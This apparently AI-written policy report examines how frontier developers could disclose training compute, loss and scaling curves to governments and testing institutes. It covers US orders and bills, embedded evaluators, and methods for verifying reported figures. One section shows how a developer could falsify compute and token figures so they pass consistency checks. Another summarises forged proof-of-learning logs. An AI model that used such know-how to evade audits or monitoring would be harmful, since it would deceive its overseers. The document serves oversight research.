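Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. One part deals with cybersecurity, and the other governs the voluntary disclosure of "covered frontier models" to the government before public release, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier draft would have asked for up to 90 days of access. The signed version cut that to 30 days but kept the classified government review, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The order also rules out requiring a licence or clearance before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

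Under the 2023 order, officials received information about training, while under the 2026 order they get early access to a nearly finished model. Testing the model shows what it can do, which is half of the evidence for claim (b), about whether lower loss still brings more capability. It doesn't show how much compute the model took or what its base model's loss was. Because the review is classified, outsiders won't learn the test results either.

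On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord. The Associated Press described it in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) as a voluntary commitment covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor checking a company's controls might see its compute records, but a voluntary accord gives outsiders no right to see them. In early October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, whose report is due about 1 February 2027. If the report recommends federal reporting, it will reach Congress in time for the first bills of the new session.

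### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The sponsors' text resembles the California, New York and Illinois laws in many places (U.S. Congress, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It uses the same compute threshold as California's SB 53 and counts the same stages of training towards it.

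Every frontier developer would publish a report when it releases a model. The report's contents would closely match SB 53's list and would not include compute, token count or loss. Large developers would also file a yearly disclosure statement much like New York's, but Commerce could prescribe only its "form and manner", while New York's office can add to the required contents.

The bill does give Commerce one way to require compute and loss figures. "Very large" developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed *independent verification organisation*. This verifier would see unredacted records and report at least every six months on whether the company's risk controls were adequate. Commerce could issue regulations adding to what the verifier's reports and the developer's replies must contain,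 including compute and loss if it thought they bore on risk. However, developers could redact trade secrets from the public version, and the bill exempts officials' copies from freedom-of-information requests.

The spending thresholds would also provide weak evidence on claim (c). Commerce would publish a list of large developers, which must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and anyone could identify the very large ones from their published assessments. But Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's projected research compute add up to about $14 billion for 2024 and 2025 alone, so readers would learn nothing new from seeing the companies they argue about most in the top tier.

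The bill would require Commerce to review the compute threshold at least every two years, taking account of better algorithms and hardware, and to publish its reasoning. These reviews could put scaling evidence on the public record. But Commerce could only raise the threshold, not lower it. If training methods keep improving as fast as Meta claims for Muse Spark, a model as capable as today's models trained with 10^26 operations may soon need too little compute to be covered.

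The provision on emergency orders handles distillation better than any of the reporting rules do. If the Secretary of Commerce issues an order against a dangerous model, it normally also applies to later models trained in substantial part on that model's outputs. To enforce this, officials would need to know which models were trained on which others' outputs, but developers don't have to name a parent model in their reports.

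Adding compute, tokens and loss to the federal report would take less drafting than adding them to SB 53. The ban on knowingly inaccurate statements covers every subject the report must include, so it would also cover the new figures. A developer could still redact them as trade secrets, but it would have to send Commerce the unredacted copy. The penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies to all frontier developers, and each day counts as a separate violation.

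If the bill passed unamended, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose a model's characteristics or training where the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. That could prevent states from requiring loss figures. A state that wants the figures would have an odd incentive to argue that investors and researchers need them, which might keep the requirement outside the ban. Arguing that they help to manage catastrophic risk would bring it within the ban.

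### Data centres and AI's role in research

H.R. 9183, the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026*, would regulate facilities instead of models. Don Beyer introduced it in June 2026 with Nanette Barragán as co-sponsor. Operators of AI facilities with a capacity or peak load above 50 megawatts would report their environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The agency would publish the reports, except for confidential commercial information. The Senate companion, S. 4727, treats connected sites as one facility and covers training, pretraining, fine-tuning and inference.

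Sen. Ed Markey's office (2026) describes the reports as covering energy-related impacts, so they would probably include electricity use. Suppose again that Run X used 300,000 megawatt-hours in 90 days, an average of about 139 megawatts. Its site would easily qualify. If the site drew the same power all year, it would report about 1.2 million megawatt-hours, and Run X would account for about a quarter of that. A reader could not separate the run's electricity use from the rest of the site's or, if the operator rented out its chips, tell whose model was being trained. The reports would be public, though, and adding up sites over several years would give a fair idea of whether the industry was still expanding.

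| Information | Order 14110 and the 2024 proposal | FRONTIER Act | H.R. 9183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a run above 10^26 operations exists | Up to six months ahead | When the developer releases the model | No |
| Amount of compute, parameters, tokens, loss | Only if Commerce asked | Only if Commerce adds them to verifiers' reports | No |
| Forecast and smaller runs | Only if Commerce asked | Only if Commerce adds them to verifiers' reports | No |
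| Size of the computing site | Location and total computing power | No | Sites above 50 megawatts |
| Energy | No | No | Probably, yearly and per site |
| Who sees it | Officials | The public, with redactions | The public, except confidential business information |

Proposals have also come from outside Congress, including a draft bill from Anthropic in October 2026 and a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation for reporting AI's role in AI research. If a model's loss fell faster than expected from the compute used, reports on how much of the research AI systems did would help explain why, but someone would first have to publish the compute and the loss.

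### The case for and against federal reporting

Supporters of the Biden-era rule presented it as a way to learn what US industry could do. The bureau wanted accurate, current information for decisions about competitiveness and defence, and it chose a fixed quarterly schedule so that companies could plan ahead. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors stress how few companies it would burden. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, praises the bill in a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, for covering only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models and for sparing smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, notes that the bill grew out of a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages.

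Commenters criticised the 2024 proposal's reporting trigger and its legal basis. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024), writing on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, objected to the use of compute thresholds. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, pointed to a mismatch between the order, which was driven by worries about broad "societal harms" such as discrimination and job losses, and the Cold War law it relied on, which was meant to secure the nation's defence.

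The threshold objection matters less for scaling evidence than for safety. A threshold decides who must report, and a scaling curve with a few models missing is still useful if the remaining figures are precise. The legal objection is more serious. Even if the Defense Production Act allows this kind of survey, its secrecy rule makes it a poor basis for evidence meant to settle a public argument, and only Congress can replace that rule with a duty to publish.

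Trump reportedly withdrew the earlier draft of the June 2026 order because he feared it would make it harder for US developers to compete with Chinese ones. That is a serious argument against a long government review, which could delay a release, but a weaker one against paperwork. The bureau estimated that all respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on its survey, or about 330 hours each if there were 15 of them. For a company that spends billions on research, a leak is the likelier harm. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

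### Prospects in the new Congress

Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of H.R. 9925 and H.R. 9183 will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control the House. Broadband Breakfast expects mandatory data-centre reports to become an active issue for the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Barragán sits. The FRONTIER Act went to the same committee.

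The FRONTIER Act has supporters in both parties, but its limits on state law may become harder to pass. Obernolte's office says the bill would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations", and Broadband Breakfast asks whether Barragán, a California Democrat, would back a national standard that displaced her own state's rules. In September 2026 Semafor reported growing behind-the-scenes agreement on a separate bipartisan Senate bill, whose text was not yet public. It also reported that some on the left wanted to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Representative Ro Khanna proposed certification of new models and a new federal agency. Members who want a pause may have little interest in a reporting law, though a pause tied to a level of compute or loss would require the same figures.

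The data-centre bill suits the new majority better, because Democrats lead both versions and voters notice electricity prices, but the Senate can still stop it. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for H.R. 9340, which asks state regulators to consider making large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats then blocked that bill on a 57–43 vote. A bill that puts new duties on data-centre operators will probably face more opposition, and Trump would have to sign it.

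The most likely federal improvement in scaling evidence is therefore an amendment to a transparency bill that Congress already wants to pass. Congress, unlike the state legislatures, has not yet enacted its list of required disclosures, so its members could add a compute figure without reopening a law. To support the amendment, they could cite OpenAI's call for all developers to publish their losses.

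## Could developers show their loss curves to a government testing institute in confidence?

The EU's AI Act lets officials see a developer's compute figure but requires them to keep it secret, and no American law yet requires developers to report a loss. A government testing institute could examine a developer's loss curve in private and tell the public only whether the loss had fallen as far as forecast. Developers could agree to this without a new law, and rivals would learn much less from the result than from a published curve.

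### What the institutes receive today

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation rely on voluntary arrangements, which mainly cover access to models. In 2023, three leading developers promised the UK government early access to their models. In August 2024, the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. These commitments don't mention training data, compute or loss.

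A developer may still tell an institute more than it has promised to. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) lists sensitive material the institutes might hold, including model parameters, private datasets, algorithmic secrets and detailed knowledge of how a company develops its models. She also warns that a company that lost trust in an institute could withhold information, and that an institute without legal powers might not know what to ask for.

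A government institute can learn little about scaling by testing a model. Mulani and Whittlestone argue in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that early access can't replace reports on training, because officials can't learn some facts by using a model and need others before it is finished. If a developer supplied its base model with full token probabilities, the institute could measure the loss itself, but it would have only one point on the curve and wouldn't know how much compute the training used.

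### What the existing proposals would share

Mulani and Whittlestone wrote their proposal before the UK had a testing institute. In their voluntary pilot, a developer would send the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence a "training run report" on any new model that was especially compute-intensive or general. The report would give the compute, the training time, the number, type and location of the chips, and the results of capability tests. The developer would send increasingly complete versions before, during and after training, ideally starting at least a month before it began. A policy manager and two specialists would analyse the reports. They could compare planned with actual compute, but they would not know whether the loss had matched its forecast.

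In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers share different information with different recipients. Only governments would receive descriptions of current and upcoming training runs, including architecture, compute, data, training objectives and techniques. Other developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks and safeguards, and a developer would have to contribute information to receive any. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether developers should report on fixed dates or when a model reaches a certain level of capability.

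Belfield leaves expected loss off a list of pre-training disclosures but wants companies to explain how they will monitor progress during a run. The explanation would probably mention loss, since developers watch it throughout pretraining, but it wouldn't have to include any loss values.

Thurnherr considers what the UK and US institutes should share with institutes in other countries. She asks whether the information is proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. By these tests, the institutes would share evaluation standards freely, decide case by case on capability forecasts, and normally withhold proprietary details of a model, except perhaps from a trusted ally. A loss curve is a proprietary detail, so a bare statement that a run went as forecast would be much easier to share.

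Only the most radical proposal explicitly includes scaling curves. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the plan depends on "total research transparency", under which the public could see nearly everything that an AI company's researchers can see, including scaling curves. A milder variant, "filtered transparency", would confine nearly all AI research to secure sites with American and Chinese auditors inside. Researchers could come and go, and model parameters could move to the data centres that serve users, but the only other things allowed to leave would be approved, partly redacted reports.

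| Proposal | Information | Recipients | Timing | Loss or scaling curves named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulani and Whittlestone | Compute, chips, test results | One UK government office | Before, during and after training | No |
| Kolt and colleagues | Architecture, compute, data, techniques | Governments only | Not fixed | No |
| Belfield | Expected compute, dates, data, capability | The public or home governments | Before training | No |
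| Thurnherr | Evaluation results, standards, forecasts | Institutes in other countries | Depends on sensitivity | No |
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, but not model parameters | Everyone | Immediately | Yes |
| Filtered transparency | Approved reports | Auditors in full, the public in part | As auditors report | No |

### A sealed forecast and a short finding

An institute could combine Belfield's early forecast with Kolt and colleagues' separation of recipients. The hypothetical developer's new model has ten times the compute of its old one. The 2022 formula describes the developer's models exactly and predicts that the loss will fall from 1.94 to 1.86.

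1. Before the run, the developer writes down its planned parameters, tokens and compute, the results of its smaller runs, its formula, and the expected loss with an error range, say 1.86 plus or minus 0.02. It gives the institute a sealed copy and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it.
2. After pretraining, the developer scores the base model on the sealed test text described earlier.
3. Two or three institute staff visit a secure room at the developer's offices, without phones or a network connection. They open the forecast, look at the loss curve and the records of compute and tokens, and fit the smaller runs themselves. This would expose a developer that had forecast a high loss in order to beat it.
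4. If the run departed from the plan, the staff recalculate the forecast from the parameters and tokens that the developer actually used. They leave without copies.
5. The institute publishes a page that names the model, gives the date of the forecast, lists the kinds of records its staff saw and states one of three findings.

The institute would report "on trend" if the loss was 1.88 or lower and "below trend" if it was higher, meaning that returns had fallen short. A halved scaling exponent would give a loss of about 1.90, so the institute would catch it. But if the developer had stated a range of plus or minus 0.04, that slowdown would have fallen inside the range. The institute should then call the result "inconclusive" whatever the loss, so that developers can't protect themselves with vague forecasts. It should do the same if the data mix had changed and the developer had no small run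 with the old recipe for comparison.

Many early findings would probably be inconclusive. This is because a range of 0.02 is only about 1 per cent of total loss, and the 2022 formula's predictions were off by more than that in tests by Videau and colleagues.

The three categories also don't distinguish a loss that matches the forecast from one that is far lower. This gap matters because loss has recently started falling faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fourth category, "above trend", would cover a model whose loss fell much further than its compute predicted.

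### Who could challenge the finding?

The developer should be able to correct factual errors before publication but not veto the result. If it still disagreed, it could publish its own figures. A second institute could repeat the visit, which would fit Thurnherr's exception for trusted allies, but the developer would have to preserve its records until then.

Independent researchers would have the hardest time, because they couldn't see the evidence. In the dispute over OpenAI's losses, for example, gw (2026) objected in *gw's Shortform* that Cotra and Denain should have considered a simpler explanation for the acceleration. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim this is certainly true, but calls it the hypothesis that others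 have to beat.

Compute figures for each run would do much to settle whether more compute or better methods explained most of the drop in loss. An institute that had seen the figures could report its conclusion without publishing them. Because the figures would stay unpublished, the institute should have to answer reasoned written questions about its findings within a fixed period, and let a few vetted outside experts see the records if its answer leaves a serious doubt. Under Kolt and colleagues' rules, such experts would not receive training details, so the developer would have to agree to their access in advance.

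### The evaluators already inside

Private evaluators have already begun to get this kind of access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that his company would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is needed because external testers usually saw a model shortly before its release, while some of the worst risks arise much earlier, when only the company is using it.

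On 15 October, Anthropic announced its first employee-level access arrangement, with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications and may request removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may explain what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

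The case for this arrangement closely resembles the case for a confidential finding. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the details the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. Evaluators are to see this information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" instead.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, they may see saved versions of models, source code, training data and technical documentation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged. Apollo's six-person team has four months. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it can establish it independently or OpenAI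 formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. A government institute should have the same right, because a developer's refusal to show its smaller runs, for example, would be informative.

An evaluator with a saved base model could measure its loss directly, but these teams' job is to look for models that act against their developers' intentions, not to judge returns to scale. METR's first assignment at OpenAI is the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, which a pretraining loss curve doesn't cover. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes the commentator Nathan Calvin, who strongly suspects that the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic contains loss figures but says he has no inside information.

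If institute staff arrived with an agreed list of scaling records, they wouldn't have to justify each item, but they would still miss anything that nobody had thought to put on the list. METR had no such list when it sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for its Frontier Risk Report. According to a Planned Obsolescence post by someone who worked on the report, the team had to show how each question bore on the risk of misaligned models. It couldn't make open-ended requests, such as one for a detailed description of the training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group within METR could discuss them.

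### Trade secrets, spies and freedom of information

Developers' most obvious objection is that officials might reveal their secrets to competitors. Pachocki conceded that publishing OpenAI's losses gave rivals a clearer picture of where the company stood, but thought it was still worth doing. OpenAI did not publish how much compute it used, however. A rival that knew both the losses and the compute could work out how efficient the company's methods were and decide whether to try to copy them. Calvin therefore goes too far in inferring from OpenAI's release that such figures can't be very sensitive.

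The secure room keeps both numbers from the public, but a visitor can memorise a loss of 1.87 much more easily than a trillion parameters. The institute would need to send few people and bar them from joining an AI company for a period afterwards. Rivals would also learn something from the published finding, though far less than from a full curve. If a competitor's largest run were reported as "below trend", a developer might decide not to pay for a similar one. Sharing figures with a government does have a legal advantage over sharing them between companies. Belfield notes that private exchanges among selected competitors can raise competition-law concerns, whereas sharing with governments should not.

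The risk of leaks to rival states calls for similar precautions. Thurnherr points out that every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and that stolen parameters or other crucial intellectual property could help a competing state catch up. A stolen loss curve would be much less useful, since it might help a government decide how much to spend on training but wouldn't give it a model. The notes on changes to the training recipe would be more useful to a spy. The staff need them only to interpret the curve, so they could read the notes in the room and leave them there.

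Freedom-of-information requests pose a limited threat to confidentiality. The UK's Freedom of Information Act exempts information that an authority received in confidence, if disclosing it would be a breach of confidence that the supplier could sue over. A separate exemption for trade secrets and commercial interests applies only if the public interest favours secrecy. The US act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that this covers information that a company customarily keeps private and gives the government under an assurance of privacy. Both laws apply only to records that the government holds, so an institute that took no copies would have little to release beyond its own notes.

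For publicly listed companies, the institute's finding may cause more trouble than the data. A "below trend" result could move the share price, so the institute would have to release it to everyone at once and keep its staff from trading on it. thezvi suggests that securities law may already be keeping Anthropic from publishing its training losses. The company recently went public and is in a quiet period until 14 December. If it released a figure now, investors might ask why its prospectus had left it out.

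### Could the institute stay independent?

An institute that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. If it reported that a company's largest run had disappointing results, the company might delay access to its next model, and the institute's safety testing would suffer. A fixed numerical rule for the three findings would help, because staff would have little discretion to soften a result. Developers should also commit to several runs in advance, so that they can't withdraw after a bad one. For their own scheme, Kolt and colleagues suggest a financial bond, which developers pay at the start and get back in stages for taking part in good faith.

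Commercial ties make the problem worse for private evaluators. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Mowshowitz has a similar doubt about Goodfire, which OpenAI reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion and whose assignment looks to him like contract work. A government institute wouldn't have these particular conflicts, which is a good reason to prefer one when both sides of the scaling dispute are meant to accept the finding.

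An institute might also have too few staff. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. His objection applies strongly to a general audit of a company's risks, but less to a check of one forecast, one large training run and a few small ones. Three people who understood scaling laws could probably do that check in a few days if the developer had prepared the records.

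### Would proof of continued returns speed up a race?

The last objection is that an official finding of undiminished returns to scaling could persuade investors to pay for larger runs and governments to treat AI as a contest, leaving less time to make the models safe.

People who favour sharing information about AI capabilities reply that this informs outsiders more than it speeds up developers. The companies pushing hardest already know how well their methods work, and shortages of chips and trained staff hold them back more than doubt does. Officials and the public know much less, so clear evidence is more likely to change what they do. Extra investment now would also use up some of the easy gains and scarce resources that would otherwise speed progress later, when the systems are more dangerous and time is more valuable.

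This argument fits test results better than scaling evidence. Officials can learn from a test result what a model can do today, whereas investors can learn from a finding about returns to scale whether the next billion dollars will buy a better model. But researchers such as Raschka already take OpenAI's published losses as proof that pretraining hasn't plateaued, so an "on trend" finding would now add little to what investors believe. The finding could also support restraint. Pachocki published the losses partly to argue that developers should agree on limits and not cross them until they can better monitor their models, and such limits would need a trusted body to confirm where each company stood.

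An "above trend" finding would be the riskiest to disclose, because rivals would learn that somebody had found a better method and that it was worth searching for. The institute could report that result to governments at once and to the public some months after the model's release, when competitors would already have tested the model and drawn their own conclusions.

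## How could anyone check that the reported figures are true?

Institutes that compare a run with its forecast and readers of public reports both rely on the developer's own records of chips, tokens and loss. A company disappointed by its largest run has a reason to distort those records. Outsiders can estimate some of the figures or test whether the reported figures are consistent with one another. To check more than that, they need cryptography or people with inside access.

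### Estimates from outside

Epoch AI bases many of its estimates for closed models on the hardware-based formula, taking chip counts and training times from company remarks, news reports and leaks. In 2023 SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at 32 to 36 per cent utilisation. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the leak implies between 1.9 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI lists 2.1 × 10^25, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) rounds to 2 × 10^25. The range is narrow only because the calculation assumes that the leak is true, which OpenAI has not confirmed. For xAI's Grok 4, Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, relying on what the company had said about its chips.

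Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to each entry in its database. "Confident" means a 90 per cent chance that the true value lies within a factor of about 3 of the listed one, "likely" means a factor of 10, and "speculative" means a factor of 30. Under the 2022 formula, a threefold error in compute lowers the predicted reducible loss by 15 per cent or raises it by 18 per cent, and a tenfold error lowers it by 29 per cent or raises it by 41 per cent. Halving the scaling exponent would leave reducible loss 19 per cent above the prediction after a tenfold increase in compute, so even a "confident" estimate can barely reveal that change and cannot reveal a milder slowdown. Such estimates are better for ranking models, because an error in the assumed utilisation partly cancels when it affects both models. Epoch AI could conclude that GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5 without knowing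 either figure precisely.

When no chip count has leaked, analysts can estimate one from a data centre's power capacity. Satellite photographs and building permits show how much cooling and electrical equipment the site has, and dividing its power by the power per chip gives a rough number of chips. The estimate depends heavily on the type of chip. Belfield cites a projection that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 would need tens of millions of H100 equivalents and 5 gigawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 5 gigawatts would power only 3.6 million actual H100s, so the projection assumes much more efficient chips. An outsider who knows a site's power but not its hardware could be wrong about its computing capacity by the same factor.

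Outsiders lack even the usual information about the newest models. OpenAI published its losses without disclosing compute. Anthropic's share-offering documents give company-wide spending without separating training from research. Any figure for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would have to rely on guesses about the number of chips and the length of the run, which are weaker evidence than the GPT-4 leak.

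### Figures that have to agree

Physical limits tie several of the reported numbers together. The fictional Run X used 100,000 H100 chips for 90 days. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the server, the network and the cooling roughly doubles that, so 1.4 kilowatts per chip is a reasonable average. The site would draw 140 megawatts, and over 2,160 hours it would use

100,000 × 1.4 kW × 2,160 h ≈ 302,000 MWh

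If the developer reported 100,000 MWh instead, each chip would have averaged less than 0.5 kilowatts, which is too low for hardware training a model. The developer might have left out cooling and servers, or its energy and hardware figures might cover different periods. Other pairs of fields allow similar tests.

| Fields compared | Result for Run X | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and hardware days | 1.4 kW per chip | About 1 to 1.7 kW for an H100 |
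| Compute and hardware days | 35 per cent utilisation | 20 to 60 per cent |
| Compute, active parameters and tokens | 6 operations per parameter per token | 6 to about 6.5 |
| Hardware days and calendar days | 100,000 chips | No more than the site can power |

Energy and compute must also agree, but testing this adds nothing once the checks in the first two rows pass. The check in the third row is the strictest because its formula leaves little room for error, but it requires the number of active parameters and the number of tokens actually processed. The EU's form doesn't reliably provide either.

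### False reports that would still pass

Typical utilisation varies by a factor of three, which gives a developer a lot of room to understate compute. Suppose Run X's developer wants its returns to look healthy. It reports its true energy use and hardware days, but gives compute as 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 2.7 × 10^26, and tokens as 20 trillion instead of 30 trillion. Utilisation comes out at a low but believable 23 per cent, and the reported parameters and tokens match the false compute figure exactly. A reader who put 1.8 × 10^26 into the scaling law would expect a reducible loss about 6 per cent higher than the law predicts for the real run. The false report would hide nearly all of the mild slowdown considered earlier, in which reducible loss is about 7 per cent higher than predicted.

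The developer's history offers some protection against false figures. If its last model ran at 35 per cent utilisation on the same chips, a reader should ask why the new one ran at only 23 per cent. A developer could also multiply energy, hardware days, calendar days, compute and tokens by the same factor, which would leave every result in the table unchanged. Only a record from somebody else, such as an electricity bill or a chip supplier's invoice, would expose that.

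Other misreporting doesn't show up in the totals. Labeling pretraining compute as reinforcement learning compute doesn't change the energy used or the hardware days, and neither does leaving out small runs that spoil a good curve. A false loss figure is consistent with any amount of compute, so somebody has to run the model to check the vertical axis of a scaling curve.

### Proofs that a run took place

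In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a way to prove after the fact that a training run took place. The trainer saves a copy of the parameters at regular intervals and logs the data and settings used in between. A verifier picks a few intervals, repeats the training from the earlier copy and checks whether the result is close enough to the later one. They suggested checking the intervals where the parameters changed most, because a forger would struggle to explain those changes. The log is meant to prove that somebody did the training that produced the final parameters. Jia and colleagues were mainly concerned with stolen models, since a thief would have the final parameters but no record of the training.

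The method suits scaling evidence fairly well. If Run X's developer deleted a third of the log to support its false report, the remaining saved copies would no longer follow from one another. But checking requires considerable computing and storage. Repeating 1 per cent of Run X would take 1,000 chips 90 days, and each saved copy of 1.5 trillion parameters takes up about 3 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, not counting the extra numbers needed to resume training. The verifier also needs the training data and the code, which are what the developer most wants to protect.

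A harder problem is that the check needs a tolerance. Chips round numbers slightly differently and add them up in varying order, so two honest runs of the same training give different results. A forged log can fall within that tolerance too. Other researchers soon produced fake logs with less compute than real training would take. In 2023 Fang, Jia and colleagues, several of whom had helped create the original scheme, published further attacks in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They argued that a formal guarantee would require a better theory of how training behaves.

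Later work has tried to shrink the tolerance or avoid repeating the computation. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) recorded rounding decisions during training so that an auditor with a different type of Nvidia chip could reproduce the result exactly. Their largest language model was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. Zero-knowledge proofs let a verifier confirm that a calculation was correct without repeating it or seeing its inputs. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) produced such proofs for the training of an image model with 10 million parameters, at about 15 minutes per training step. Run X's model has 150,000 times as many parameters and would need a great many steps, so this method is not practical for frontier training today.

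*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way for a developer to prove which data produced a given model, and therefore how much data and compute the training took. The developer commits in advance to the random number that determines the order of the data, so it can't rearrange the log later. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect fades. If the log claims that the model saw a passage between two saved copies, the later copy should show that temporary improvement. This check takes far less compute than repeating the training. In experiments on models much smaller than frontier ones, the procedures caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. A developer could probably still hide a small share of the data, and the verifier again has to see the log.

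This is the most useful of the proposals for scaling because it concerns the number of tokens the model processed, including repeated text. The false report on Run X was so hard to catch because its token count was false.

### Finding runs that nobody reported

These proofs start from a run that the developer has declared. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to detect undeclared runs. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model parameters held in the chip's memory. The owner would keep a training log for every large run, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and demand the log of the run that produced each fingerprint. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

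Random samples are good at detecting large lies. If 20 per cent of a company's chips had worked on a hidden run, a sample of 30 fingerprints would include at least one from that run 99.9 per cent of the time. With 5 per cent of the chips, the chance falls to 79 per cent, and inspectors would need 59 fingerprints to reach 95 per cent. Sampling would help verify scaling evidence by showing how many chips actually worked on a run and whether a developer had left out small runs or failed attempts.

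Shavit's scheme needs new software that owners can't tamper with, a registry of chips, and a reliable form of proof-of-learning, which doesn't exist yet. Belfield describes a simpler version, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips and treats a late answer as a sign that the chip may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. Belfield would combine this with anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres and, eventually, inspections whose results should match the reports. That would support the hardware-days figure but provide no evidence about loss.

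South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed zero-knowledge proofs for test results, which would let a developer show that a model with a published fingerprint got a stated score without sharing its parameters. The cost of these proofs also rises steeply with model size. Until it falls, rerunning the fingerprinted base model under an inspector's supervision is the cheaper way to check a loss figure.

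### Auditors, suppliers and staff

Financial auditors test samples of a company's records and ask third parties, such as banks, to confirm balances directly. An auditor could check compute in the same way, by asking a cloud provider how many chips it had delivered and for how long, and comparing the answer with the hardware days on the form. Accountants already give limited assurance on non-financial figures such as greenhouse gas emissions, so a signed opinion on chip-hours would be similar to work they already do. An auditor hired under the Illinois law could do this, but only if the reports required by the law included the figure.

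Anthropic's contracts show the limits of this method. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists deals with Google and Amazon under which Anthropic owes minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. An invoice would therefore show how many chips Anthropic could have used, which limits how far it could overstate a run but doesn't reveal an understated one. The suppliers also have a financial interest in Anthropic. Amazon and Google each hold shares in it worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) describes a programme, Anthropic Direct, in which the company buys chips and installs them in rented data centres. As a developer runs more of its own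 machines, fewer outsiders can confirm what those machines did.

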